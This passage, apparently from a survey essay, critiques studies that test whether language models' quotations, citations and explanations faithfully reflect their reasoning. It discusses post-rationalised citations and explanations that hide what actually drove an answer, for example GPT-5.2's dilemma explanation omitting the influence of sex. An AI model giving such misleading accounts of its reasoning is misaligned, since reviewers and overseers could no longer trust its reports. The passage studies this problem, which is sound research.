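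The examples are convincing for those particular texts, but the claim is about whole tasks. The example of women running and men walking comes from the same inference task as the swing example, and almost any reader who sees "women" and "men" will understand the label. Even there, readers supply a missing premise without noticing. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same scene, since two women can run while two men walk somewhere else.

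Taken strictly, then, the argument applies to all classification. The span "a tedious mess" doesn't state that tedium is a fault in a film, and no span states the rule for using it as evidence. So the strict argument gives no reason to single out commonsense tasks.

A more useful standard is whether readers can infer the label from the spans using what they already know. Film reviews mostly meet this standard, since crowd workers in Jain and colleagues' study nearly always got the sentiment right from the human-marked evidence alone. Spans fall short when the reason for a label lies outside the text or is the absence of something from it. This happens in ordinary classification as well as in reasoning tasks, and it can affect one label and not another, as when an insult can justify "attack" but no phrase can justify "no attack".

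How well someone can check a prediction from a highlighted word also depends on who is reading. A professional coder who sees "fall" highlighted knows to look for how the patient fell and how often. The patient can confirm that the word is in the record but cannot tell from it whether the code is right.

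## Tests of language models asked to quote their evidence

A language model asked for a label and the words supporting it usually gives genuine quotations, because it can copy a sentence from its input about as easily as it can write a new one. A program can check the quotations by string matching. However, a match doesn't show that the label depended on the quoted words, because the model has the whole text available even if it writes the quotation before the label. If a review praises the songs and attacks the plot, a user could ask for evidence that the review is positive, then for evidence that it is negative, and get a real quotation both times.

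Elbakian and Carton tested external faithfulness, meaning whether a model tends to quote better evidence when its label is right than when it is wrong. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 300 texts from each of five datasets.

- MultiRC: is a proposed answer to a question about a paragraph true or false?
- SciFact: does a research abstract support a claim, contradict it or contain no relevant information?
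- WikiAttack: is a comment by a Wikipedia editor a personal attack?
- Evidence Inference: according to a clinical article, did a treatment increase an outcome, decrease it or make no significant difference?
- HealthFC: does a medical document support a health claim, refute it or leave it open?

Elbakian and Carton counted a failure when string matching found no valid quotation in the model's answer. GPT-4 failed on none of the WikiAttack comments, 0.3% of the SciFact abstracts and 2% of the MultiRC paragraphs. GPT-4 Turbo, a variant they used for the longer documents and consider weaker, failed on 15% of the HealthFC documents and 40% of the Evidence Inference articles. Gemini failed on 25% of the Evidence Inference articles, but on less than 5% of the texts in every other dataset.

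### Seven ways of asking

The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy under all seven prompting conditions on the three datasets with shorter texts. Every condition except the first includes two solved examples per label.

| What the prompt contains or requests | MultiRC | SciFact | WikiAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, no examples | 88.7 | 85.3 | 74.3 |
| Label only | 89.3 | 84.3 | 77.7 |
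| Label, then quotations | 89.7 | 87.0 | 79.0 |
| Quotations, then label | 86.1 | 83.3 | 74.3 |
| Text plus the human-marked evidence | 88.7 | 94.7 | 81.3 |
| Human-marked evidence without the text | 82.7 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| Text without the human-marked evidence | 66.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 |

Asking for quotations made little difference to accuracy on these datasets. It helped more with the longer documents, where GPT-4's accuracy rose by 7.9 points on Evidence Inference and 5.0 on HealthFC when it quoted first. Whether the quotations came before or after the label had no consistent effect.

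The last row reports a partial dependence check. Accuracy fell sharply without the human-marked evidence, so the models did need those passages. But the experiment removed the passages annotators had marked, which can differ from the ones the model quoted.

### Wrong labels and bad quotations

Elbakian and Carton compared the quotations with the human-marked evidence, separately for right and wrong labels. These are GPT-4's average scores when it quoted first:

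| Dataset | F1, right labels | F1, wrong labels | Recall, wrong labels | Precision, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| SciFact | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| WikiAttack | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| HealthFC | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The gap on SciFact is huge, and it would be very good news for a reviewer.

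The recall and precision columns suggest a more mundane explanation for part of this result. On SciFact, the quotations for wrong labels had an average recall of 0.75 and an average precision of 0.12, but the items that raise the recall must largely be different from those that raise the precision. If GPT-4 had typically quoted three quarters of the marked evidence along with a lot of irrelevant text, a typical item would have an F1 of about 0.21, almost twice the reported average.

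Items with no human-marked evidence would produce this pattern. Suppose annotators marked nothing in an abstract because it contains no relevant information, but GPT-4 wrongly labels the claim "supported" and quotes a sentence. There was no marked evidence to miss, so a common scoring convention sets recall to 1, while precision and F1 are 0. If GPT-4 instead labels the item correctly and quotes nothing, the convention gives it a perfect score. On such items, a correct label and a high evidence score go together almost by definition.

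Items with no marked evidence could account for much of the gap in average F1 between right and wrong labels. GPT-4 got 249 SciFact labels right and 50 wrong. If 83 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones had no marked evidence (both counts are invented), removing those items would lower the average F1 for right labels from 0.76 to 0.64 and raise the average for wrong labels from 0.11 to about 0.28. The gap would shrink from 0.65 to 0.36.

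The other datasets support this reading. In WikiAttack, only attacks come with marked evidence, and its gap is as large as SciFact's. In MultiRC and Evidence Inference, every label has marked evidence, and GPT-4's gaps are 0.12 and 0.24. Gemini's results are harder to judge because several of its F1 scores are higher than its recall and precision allow, so the three can't be averages over the same items. Still, its precision was higher for right labels on all five datasets. I think the link between bad quotations and wrong labels is real, but a good part of the headline gap probably comes from texts with nothing to quote.

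A reviewer could catch some false alarms by checking whether the quoted text supports the model's label. If a model calls a harmless comment an attack and quotes a harmless sentence, the reviewer can see that the quotation doesn't support the label. But if the model misses an attack, it returns "no attack" and an empty list, so the reviewer has no quotation to check.

### Missed, confounding and misread evidence

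To find out why the models made mistakes, Elbakian and Carton sorted the wrong labels by two facts: whether the quotations had high recall, and whether the model got the label right once the prompt included the human-marked evidence. They call evidence missed if recall was low and the extra evidence fixed the label. If recall was high and the extra evidence fixed the label, they blame confounding text that the model had also quoted. If recall was high and the label stayed wrong, the model had misread the evidence. GPT-4's errors divide like this:

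| Dataset | Missed | Confounding | Misread | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 5 | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| SciFact | 5 | 30 | 8 | 7 |
| WikiAttack | 0 | 26 | 46 | 5 |
| Evidence Inference | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| HealthFC | 40 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Elbakian and Carton find this hopeful because a person can correct the error when a model quotes the right passage but misreads it. On HealthFC, however, most errors came from missed evidence, and in those cases the quotations would not have shown a reader the relevant passage.

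Texts without marked evidence complicate this table too. When the prompt supplies the human-marked evidence and there is none, the empty field largely reveals the label "no information". That could explain many of the 30 confounding cases on SciFact. A similar effect probably explains why GPT-4 classified Wikipedia comments best (91.7%) when it received only the marked words, since an empty input suggests that the comment contains no attack. Some of the 46 "misread" cases on WikiAttack may also be harmless comments with no evidence to misread.

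GPT-4 wasn't always wrong to omit a marked passage from its quotations. In 38 of the 50 Evidence Inference articles where its quotations had low recall, GPT-4 gave the right label both with the marked evidence supplied and with that evidence removed. Elbakian and Carton conclude that these articles contained other usable evidence. That is plausible because long articles repeat their findings, but GPT-4 may also have learned from its training data how the treatments compare.

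### Verbatim quotations from newer models

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 have long been superseded, and the closest repetition on recent models is by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim in their answers. A program checked the quotations, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses. A language model then judged whether the quotations alone supported each claim in full. The table shows the results as percentages of each model's claims.

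| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Quotation fully supports it | Same, after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most of the larger models now rarely fail the quotation check. Their quotations support their claims much less reliably, and accurate copying is a poor predictor of support. Claude Opus 5 made no copying errors (2% of its claims had no quotation), but its quotations fully supported barely a third of its claims.

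Most of the failures were partial, and 97.7% of Claude Opus 5's claims had at least some support. For example, an answer might recommend a drug for people over 40 with diabetes but quote a sentence that mentions diabetes and not age. The last column shows that the guideline sections usually did contain the missing words. In those cases the guideline supported the claim, but the model had quoted too little. A clinician would still have to open the guideline to check the claim, which the quotation was meant to make unnecessary.

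The study has no human-marked evidence and doesn't score the answers as right or wrong, so it can't show whether Elbakian and Carton's link between bad evidence and wrong labels holds for these models. Another result suggests the link is weak in longer answers. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, audited the citations in 879 answers and found no detectable association between citing a wrong paper and failing the benchmark's requirement that answers be grounded in evidence. Of the answers that met the requirement despite a wrong-paper citation, 73% also cited a source that supported them. One bad citation among several is a much weaker sign of error than a bad quotation that is a label's only evidence.

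Developers can also build the quotation check into the model. Signé (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapts speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, so that any explicitly quoted span must appear word for word in the supplied documents. In earlier systems that mix quotation with free text, fewer than 40% of quotations in technical fields were exact. The method makes the output somewhat less fluent, and its guarantee applies only if the model switches into its quoting mode when it should.

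### Removing the words a model names

None of these experiments tests whether a prediction depended on what the model quoted. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, worked out a way to do this without access to a model's probabilities, which many providers don't reveal. For film reviews, their self-consistency check works like this:

1. The model labels a review as positive or negative.
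2. The user asks it to list the most important words, without which nobody could determine the sentiment.
3. A program replaces those words in the review with a marker for redacted text.
4. In a new chat session, the same model labels the redacted review. It may answer "unknown".

If the model can no longer classify the review, the list counts as faithful. The test uses a new session because the old one contains the model's first answer and its list, and either could influence the second label. It allows the answer "unknown" because the model would otherwise have to guess, and might guess the original label.

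Madsen and colleagues ran the check on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using only texts the models had classified correctly, and found no simple pattern. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters gave faithful word lists for two of the four tasks, but not for film reviews. Mistral 7B, a tenth of its size, did far better than any other model on film reviews. When the models redacted the text themselves, Falcon 40B did best on film reviews. A user can't assume that a model whose word lists are faithful on one task will give faithful lists on another.

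The check is rather strict for quoted evidence. Like a comprehensiveness score, it penalizes a list that includes only some of a text's repeated evidence. Such a list should fail under this prompt, which required the model to name every word it needed. But a user who asks for "the parts that support the label" hasn't asked for all of them, so a quotation could fail this test even though the model relied on it.

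### Named words against random words

A failed check means more when there is a baseline to compare it with. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) masked the words that a model named as its evidence and compared the effect with masking the same number of other words. At first the test hardly worked. On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, some models gave nearly every pair the same label. For Mistral and Llama 2, masking the entire input changed less than 2% of the labels, so no explanation could have passed.

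They then trained the models to classify well on the task and repeated the test. The table shows how often the label changed on e-SNLI, in per cent.

| Masked words | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Chosen at random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Highest-scoring by gradient | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Marked by humans | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

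On one dataset, the words that the model named mattered less to its prediction than random words did, for two of the three models. This is partly because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left fewer words to mask. On the other two datasets, fact-checking and medical biographies, the named words mattered more than random ones, but always less than the words chosen by the best gradient method. The models are small by today's standards, so the exact numbers won't carry over to current ones.

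### Training a model to name the right word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to train models to explain their own predictions faithfully. Nobody can write down the true explanation of a model's prediction, so they used ablation to find a substitute. When a model was asked for the most important word, they counted as correct the word whose redaction most lowered the probability of the model's own label. They trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such examples, mixed with some of the models' original training data to preserve their other skills.

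When the smaller model classified the sentiment of tweets, redacting the word it chose as evidence changed its label 12% of the time before training and 30% afterwards. Redacting the words found by measurement changed the label only 34% of the time, because most tweets have no single word that decides the label. The trained model was therefore close to what any one-word explanation could achieve. Training on correct labels alone had almost no effect (12.6%). On news topics, the smaller model's word choices got worse, from 25% to 20%, while the larger model's improved.

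Some of the improvement carried over to other settings. The larger model, trained only on tweets, chose better words for sentence pairs (by 7 points) and for news topics (by 4 points). It also got better at rewriting a text to change its own label, although it was trained only to name words.

The models may have learned which kinds of words usually matter, rather than what happened in a particular prediction. Doi and colleagues checked for this in the words the larger model chose. On tweets it tended to pick words like "not" and "hate", while on news it switched to names such as "Iraq" and "Google". They take this as a sign of a more general ability, but a model with good general knowledge of sentiment and news would make the same switch. The distinction matters to a user mainly when a prediction has an unusual cause, because a model relying on general knowledge would then pick the wrong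 word.

### Edits that change the model's own answer

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in which a model changes words in the text instead of naming them. They had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, label a text, edit it as little as possible to change the label, and then label the edited version. They counted an edit as faithful if the label changed.

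Faithfulness rose with model size, by about 12 percentage points per doubling. On film reviews, the smallest Qwen model changed its own label 17% of the time and the largest 94%. The trend was already flattening, as Llama went from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, but reached only 82% at 70 billion.

I'd be careful about reading this as growing self-knowledge. In one sample exchange, the model turns a complaint that a film was dull and predictable into praise for an engaging and enjoyable one. Almost any competent classifier would change its label after that edit, whatever the first label had depended on. Larger models write better edits and classify more accurately, and both would raise the score even if the model had no access to its own reasons. Madsen and colleagues similarly argue that a model that imitates people well enough in both steps will be consistent with itself.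 The edits also went beyond the obvious evidence, since only 54% of the largest Qwen model's changes to film reviews fell inside the passages that humans had marked.

In another version of the prompt, the one closest to a request for an extractive rationale, the model first lists the words that caused its label and then edits only those. This brought the edits closer to the human-marked evidence in most cases. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it also made them less faithful, but their full results are more mixed. Averaged over all models and both tasks, the word list brought almost no gain in faithfulness. The label changed 62% of the time with the plain prompt, 63% with the word list, and 65% when the model could see its earlier answer. For the three largest Qwen models on film reviews, the word list lowered the rate by 7 to 11 points.

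### Citations: supporting a claim and being used for it

Most people encounter quoted evidence as citations. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer that cites them. A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the passage to produce the claim. A model that learned the capital of Uganda in training can answer from memory and cite a passage that happens to agree, in which case the citation is correct but not faithful.

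*Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), on an AI system for sustainable finance, defines a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. These are the quotation, support and dependence checks, applied to a whole document instead of a span.

Correctness alone can be hard to judge. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes answers that cite a real and suitable source but drop a critical qualifier or reverse the direction of a finding. Because such claims are neither plainly supported nor plainly invented, the study grades them on a five-level scale. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models are better at picking the right document than the right words in it. In one of its comparisons, a Qwen model's F1 for cited spans rose from 6 to 24 out of 100, while its F1 for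 cited documents fell from 58 to 49.

The obvious way to test whether a model used a source is to remove the source and ask again. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores use separately from whether the answer and its citations are correct, and counts a source as influential if removing it changes either the answer or the pattern of citations. A change in the citations alone is weak evidence that the model used the source, because a model can't cite a document that is no longer there.

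### Four words in the wrong passage

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, use a test by Wallat and colleagues that leaves the cited source in place. In their example, a model answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and correctly cites an article about Ledger. They copy four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When asked again, the model gives the same answer but cites the plot summary.

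Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on one based on web pages. Three search agents that other teams had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers did about as badly. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of roughly seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

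Their main addition is a control without the planted words. In one version of the test, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and the model cited that passage again in 79% to 90% of cases. The rate was 100% without the planted words, so the high rate with them is not evidence of misattribution.

Khan and Bhuyan call the moved citations unfaithful, which I think goes too far. The altered passage now contains part of the answer, so the model may have drawn on it in the second run. The test does show that a few matching words can outweigh a passage that properly supports the claim, but it doesn't measure how many of the original citations were unfaithful. A citation that didn't move may also have been added after the answer was written, to a passage that simply matched the answer better.

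### Tracing a citation inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the decision to cite inside Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a similar sentence about something else. At the end of the answer, they measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation marker over ending the sentence. They then copied internal activations, the numbers a component passes on, from one run into the other. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the copying, the component has restored (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 50% of the difference.

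No single component controls citation. In the early layers, the model seems to detect that "Uganda" occurs in both the document and the question. Copying the activation at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Components in the middle layers then add to the signal. Amplifying the important ones restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

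The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that matching names may trigger the citation, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. That would explain why four planted words can move a citation. But they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap. The design also favours name-matching, because only the relevant document mentions Uganda. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital, where matching names would lead to a false citation.

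### Self-explanations by the sentence

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) applies the deletion tests to whole sentences, which avoids most of the trouble with broken text. The models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. An attribution method picks the facts that influenced one sentence of a biography. The model then writes again, once with only those facts and once without them, and another program scores how far each new text still implies the original sentence. If the selection is good, the first score is much higher than the second.

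The paper compares the models' self-explanations with its own method, a small network trained to predict which facts mattered. For Llama 3.1, the network scored 0.108 and self-explanation scored 0.066. For Gemma 2, the network scored 0.228 and self-explanation scored 0.289, the best of all the methods that don't need access to the model's internals. The paper's text nevertheless describes the network as better than self-explanation on this measure.

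The ranking depends heavily on how the new texts are scored. When Rezaee and colleagues instead used a similarity score to compare wording and meaning, the score for Gemma's explanation dropped to −0.065, meaning the biography written without the chosen facts was closer to the original sentence than the one written from those facts alone. The methods could also select different numbers of facts, which can distort such scores, as Huang and Chan showed for tokens.

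## Tests of free-text explanations compared with spans

A free-text explanation can state the background knowledge, inferences and rules that spans leave out. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, Wiegreffe and colleagues give the human explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

However, nobody can confirm the hamburger sentence by searching for it in the question. A program can match any phrases that the explanation copies from the input, but checking the claim itself requires a reader who knows whether it is true. As Sun points out, a free-text explanation isn't part of the input, so researchers also can't use a deletion test, in which they would remove it and see whether the prediction changes.

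Free text also fits badly into the select-then-predict design. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a small language model, T5, to choose the answer to a commonsense question from the answer options and a human explanation, without the question itself. It got 84.8% right with three options and 68.6% with five, compared with 90.4% and 80.8% for a model that also received the question, so the explanations were not sufficient on their own. When another model wrote the explanations from the question alone, the first model's accuracy dropped to 53.5% and 45.5%.

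Most systems that write free-text explanations use one model to produce both the label and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the two are connected inside T5. They checked whether added noise damaged both to a similar degree, and whether gradients marked the same input words as important for both. The results were mostly encouraging, but the researchers treat such a connection as necessary, not sufficient, for faithfulness.

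### Explanations that restate the label

An explanation leaks the label if its wording gives the label away without supporting it. For the yes-or-no question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, a human-written explanation lists three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. "The answer is True" and a restatement of the question as a claim that he could ride a horse both explain nothing, but they would score very well on a test of how easily a second model can guess the label from the explanation.

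Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, start from a test of this kind and then correct it. The basic score compares two evaluator models, one with the explanation and one without:

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \big[\log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ the explanation and $y$ the correct label. If the evaluators give the correct label a probability of 0.6 with the explanation and 0.5 without it, the score is log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18. If the probability with the explanation is 1, the score is 0.69, the maximum when the evaluators would otherwise be guessing between two answers.

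The correction has three steps:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Integrated gradients then shows which words it relies on. The model is simple on purpose, so that it picks up giveaways such as "True" and not chains of reasoning.
2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible label, while the correct label stays the same. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False" in an example whose label is still "true".
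3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to rely on what works equally well in each of them. The giveaway words now point both ways, so it learns to ignore them.

The table gives the scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

| Explanation | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.115 |
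| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Without the correction, the bare answer scores more than five times as high as the facts and close to the maximum of 0.69. With the correction, adding the answer to the facts barely changes the score. Some leakage remains, since the bare answer still scores a third as high as the facts.

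Jiang and colleagues also scored explanations by four language models. The scores ranked the models in the same order as people's ratings, with GPT-4 first at 0.283 and Flan-T5, a much smaller model, last at 0.061. GPT-4's explanations scored much higher than the human-written facts, perhaps because those facts leave the reader to work out the reasoning. For individual explanations, the scores had a modest correlation of 0.36 with people's ratings, compared with 0.05 for an earlier measure called REV.

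RORA is a version of the support check. It scores explanations using a separate model and the correct label, so a high score doesn't show that the explained model relied on the reasons it gave. RORA also doesn't test whether those reasons are true. A made-up claim that every film actor has to learn to ride would still point to the right answer about Chuck Norris.

Extractive rationales can also leak labels, for example when a selector keeps one word for "positive" and two for "negative". Readers notice leakage more easily in free text, because "The answer is True" is plainly not a reason, but they are unlikely to suspect that the number of selected words encodes the label.

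### The insertion test

One way to test a free-text explanation is to add something to the input and see whether the explanation mentions it. Atanasova and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. It works like this:

1. The model labels a text.
2. A program inserts a word, such as an adjective before a noun.
3. The model labels the altered text in a fresh session and explains its answer.
4. If the label has changed, the word influenced the prediction, and the program checks whether the new explanation mentions it.

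Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give two examples from Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters. The first pairs a sentence about a teacher warning her students about their behaviour in a museum with one about her trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model labels the pair neutral. When "exultantly" is inserted before "enjoy", the model changes its label to contradiction. Its explanation, that the warning contradicts the idea of the class "exultantly enjoying the field trip", passes the test.

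In the second example, a man is sweeping the ground while somebody enters a building, and the task is to classify whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model gives "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When "building" is changed to "greyish building", the model gives "entailment" 93.8%, and its new explanation is that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This is a sensible reason for the correct label, so it would pass most support checks, but it doesn't mention "greyish", the word that changed the answer.

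The original score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by always repeating the whole input, just as a rationale can be perfectly sufficient by including the whole text. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore argues that a useful explanation must also leave out words that have no influence. It replaces the share with a correlation between whether the explanation mentions a word and how much the model's probabilities change.

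Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. Siegel and colleagues simplify the score to Phi-CCT, the correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the inserted word changed the label, and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a program makes 100 insertions:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the label | 40 | 10 |
| Didn't change the label | 15 | 35 |

$$\phi = \frac{40 \times 35 - 10 \times 15}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 55 \times 45}} = \frac{1250}{2487} \approx 0.50$$

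A score of 1 means the explanations mention exactly the influential words, and 0 means that whether a word is mentioned carries no information about its influence. A model that repeats the whole input scores 0, because its mentions don't vary with influence.

Phi-CCT depends heavily on how often insertions change the label. Suppose the same model mentions 80% of the influential words and 30% of the others, but only 20 insertions in 1,000 change the label. The model then makes 16 correct mentions and 294 needless ones, and its score falls from 0.50 to 0.15. Siegel and colleagues found that influential insertions are normally this rare. On one commonsense task, only 1.4% of insertions changed the large Qwen model's answer. When most insertions don't matter, needless mentions lower the score more than omissions do, so the same model seems more faithful when a user asks for short explanations.

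They propose a second measure, which combines the two mention rates across explanations requested at several lengths, so that the rarity of influential words doesn't affect it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses a simpler measure of the same sort for whole pieces of information. The model ends its answer with a line listing the supplied pieces it relied on. Leaving out an influential piece is an omission, and listing one without influence is a false attribution. The score is one minus the average of the two error rates. In the invented example, the average of 20% and 30% is 25%, so the score is 0.75 whether influential words are common or rare.

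Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that, within each family, larger models did better on every measure. But they warn that these were commonsense tasks, where an accurate model has little incentive to give a convincing but false explanation. The trend may not hold where a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

The insertion test also checks very little of each explanation. The explanation of the museum example passes because it contains "exultantly", and the test doesn't check the rest. A program that only searches for the word will miss a paraphrase and count a denial such as "the word 'exultantly' made no difference" as a mention.

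### Training models to mention what changed their answer

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used the insertion test as a training signal. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The program then inserts "secretly" before "stays late", and the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. The new explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions "secretly" and 0 if it doesn't. If an inserted word doesn't change the answer, the explanation gets 0 for mentioning the word and 1 for leaving it out.

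The model was trained with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it wrote 16 explanations, and training made those with higher rewards than the rest more likely. Influential insertions made up half of the data, so a model couldn't do well by always mentioning the insertion or never mentioning it.

The two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each had 8 billion parameters. Their Phi-CCT scores were near zero before training. With single-word insertions, training raised the score to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With inserted hints from a user, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the scores reached 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. If both kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.664 means that in about 83% of cases the explanation mentions an insertion that influenced the answer or omits one that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

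Scores stayed high on tasks that the models hadn't trained on, with a top score of 0.691. Transfer from one kind of insertion to the other was much weaker. After training on single words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints, which corresponds to agreement in about 59% of cases. Qwen showed no transfer from words to hints, and neither model showed any from hints to words.

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For single words, the correlation between their replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.537 for Llama, and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. Even after this training, the models didn't mention the influential words in their explanations. For hints, Cheah and colleagues report 0.664 and 0.607, the same figures as for reinforcement learning, so one pair may be a copying error.

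The high scores on hints may require less self-knowledge than they seem to. When the model explains its answer, its context includes both the hint and the answer. If the hint says the teacher believes the answer is A, it is more likely to have mattered when the model answered A than when it answered B. A model could therefore score well by mentioning the teacher whenever its answer matches the teacher's. That rule would carry over to new tasks with similar hints but not to single inserted words, which roughly matches the results.

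Another problem is that the labels for influence came from each model before training. Training can change a model's decisions, and Cheah and colleagues didn't measure by how much, so part of the gain may come from decisions that shifted towards the old labels. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. That avoids false mentions but gives the reader less to check. The models didn't start copying large parts of the prompt, which would have been the obvious way to cheat.

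### Predicting what the model will do next

Other researchers test explanations by checking whether they help someone predict the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the most optimistic paper of this kind. The researchers gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of patients, employees and other people, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. For example, a model might judge that a man in his forties with a certain kind of chest pain doesn't have heart disease.

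Five other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar person, once with its explanation and once without. The second person came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. This avoids the odd sentences that random insertions produce. (Siegel is also an author of the paper that introduced Phi-CCT, its 2024 forerunner and the training study.)

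The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or a third. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong guesses, after subtracting any right guesses they made wrong.

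Some of this gain could come from a general explanation of why somebody might give a certain answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues had other models explain the same answers. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger, so the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

For between 5% and 15% of explanations, however, all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the "principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Both choices kill the men, but nothing in the explanation suggests that their sex mattered. Such an unstated effect of sex doesn't seem to be typical of the failures. When models predicted people's income, changes in education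 and occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in sex, race and age made little difference.

### Whether such explanations deserve credit

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* gives a reason to doubt this optimism, though it is about how language models explain human decisions. It distinguishes between predicting a decision, writing a plausible reason for it, and explaining it. A system could do the first two without the third. The paper therefore recommends comparing any supposed explanation with one invented by a writer who is told the decision and tries only to sound plausible.

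This argument weakens studies of models explaining their own decisions if they only ask people how convincing an explanation is. It weakens the study by Mayne and colleagues less, because a second model, which could only offer a plausible story about the same answer, did worse. But the result doesn't quite show that a model can inspect its own decisions. A model that puts a lot of weight on education when it predicts income may also tend to mention education. Its explanations would then help predict its answers even if it wrote them without any access to how it had reached a particular one.

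Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that current tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, for three reasons. A model can give different answers and explanations when it runs twice on the same prompt, so one run proves little. A trivial change, such as a missing comma, can change its answer. And if the evidence is masked automatically, the model may keep its answer by falling back on what it learned in training, or refuse to answer because the text looks strange.

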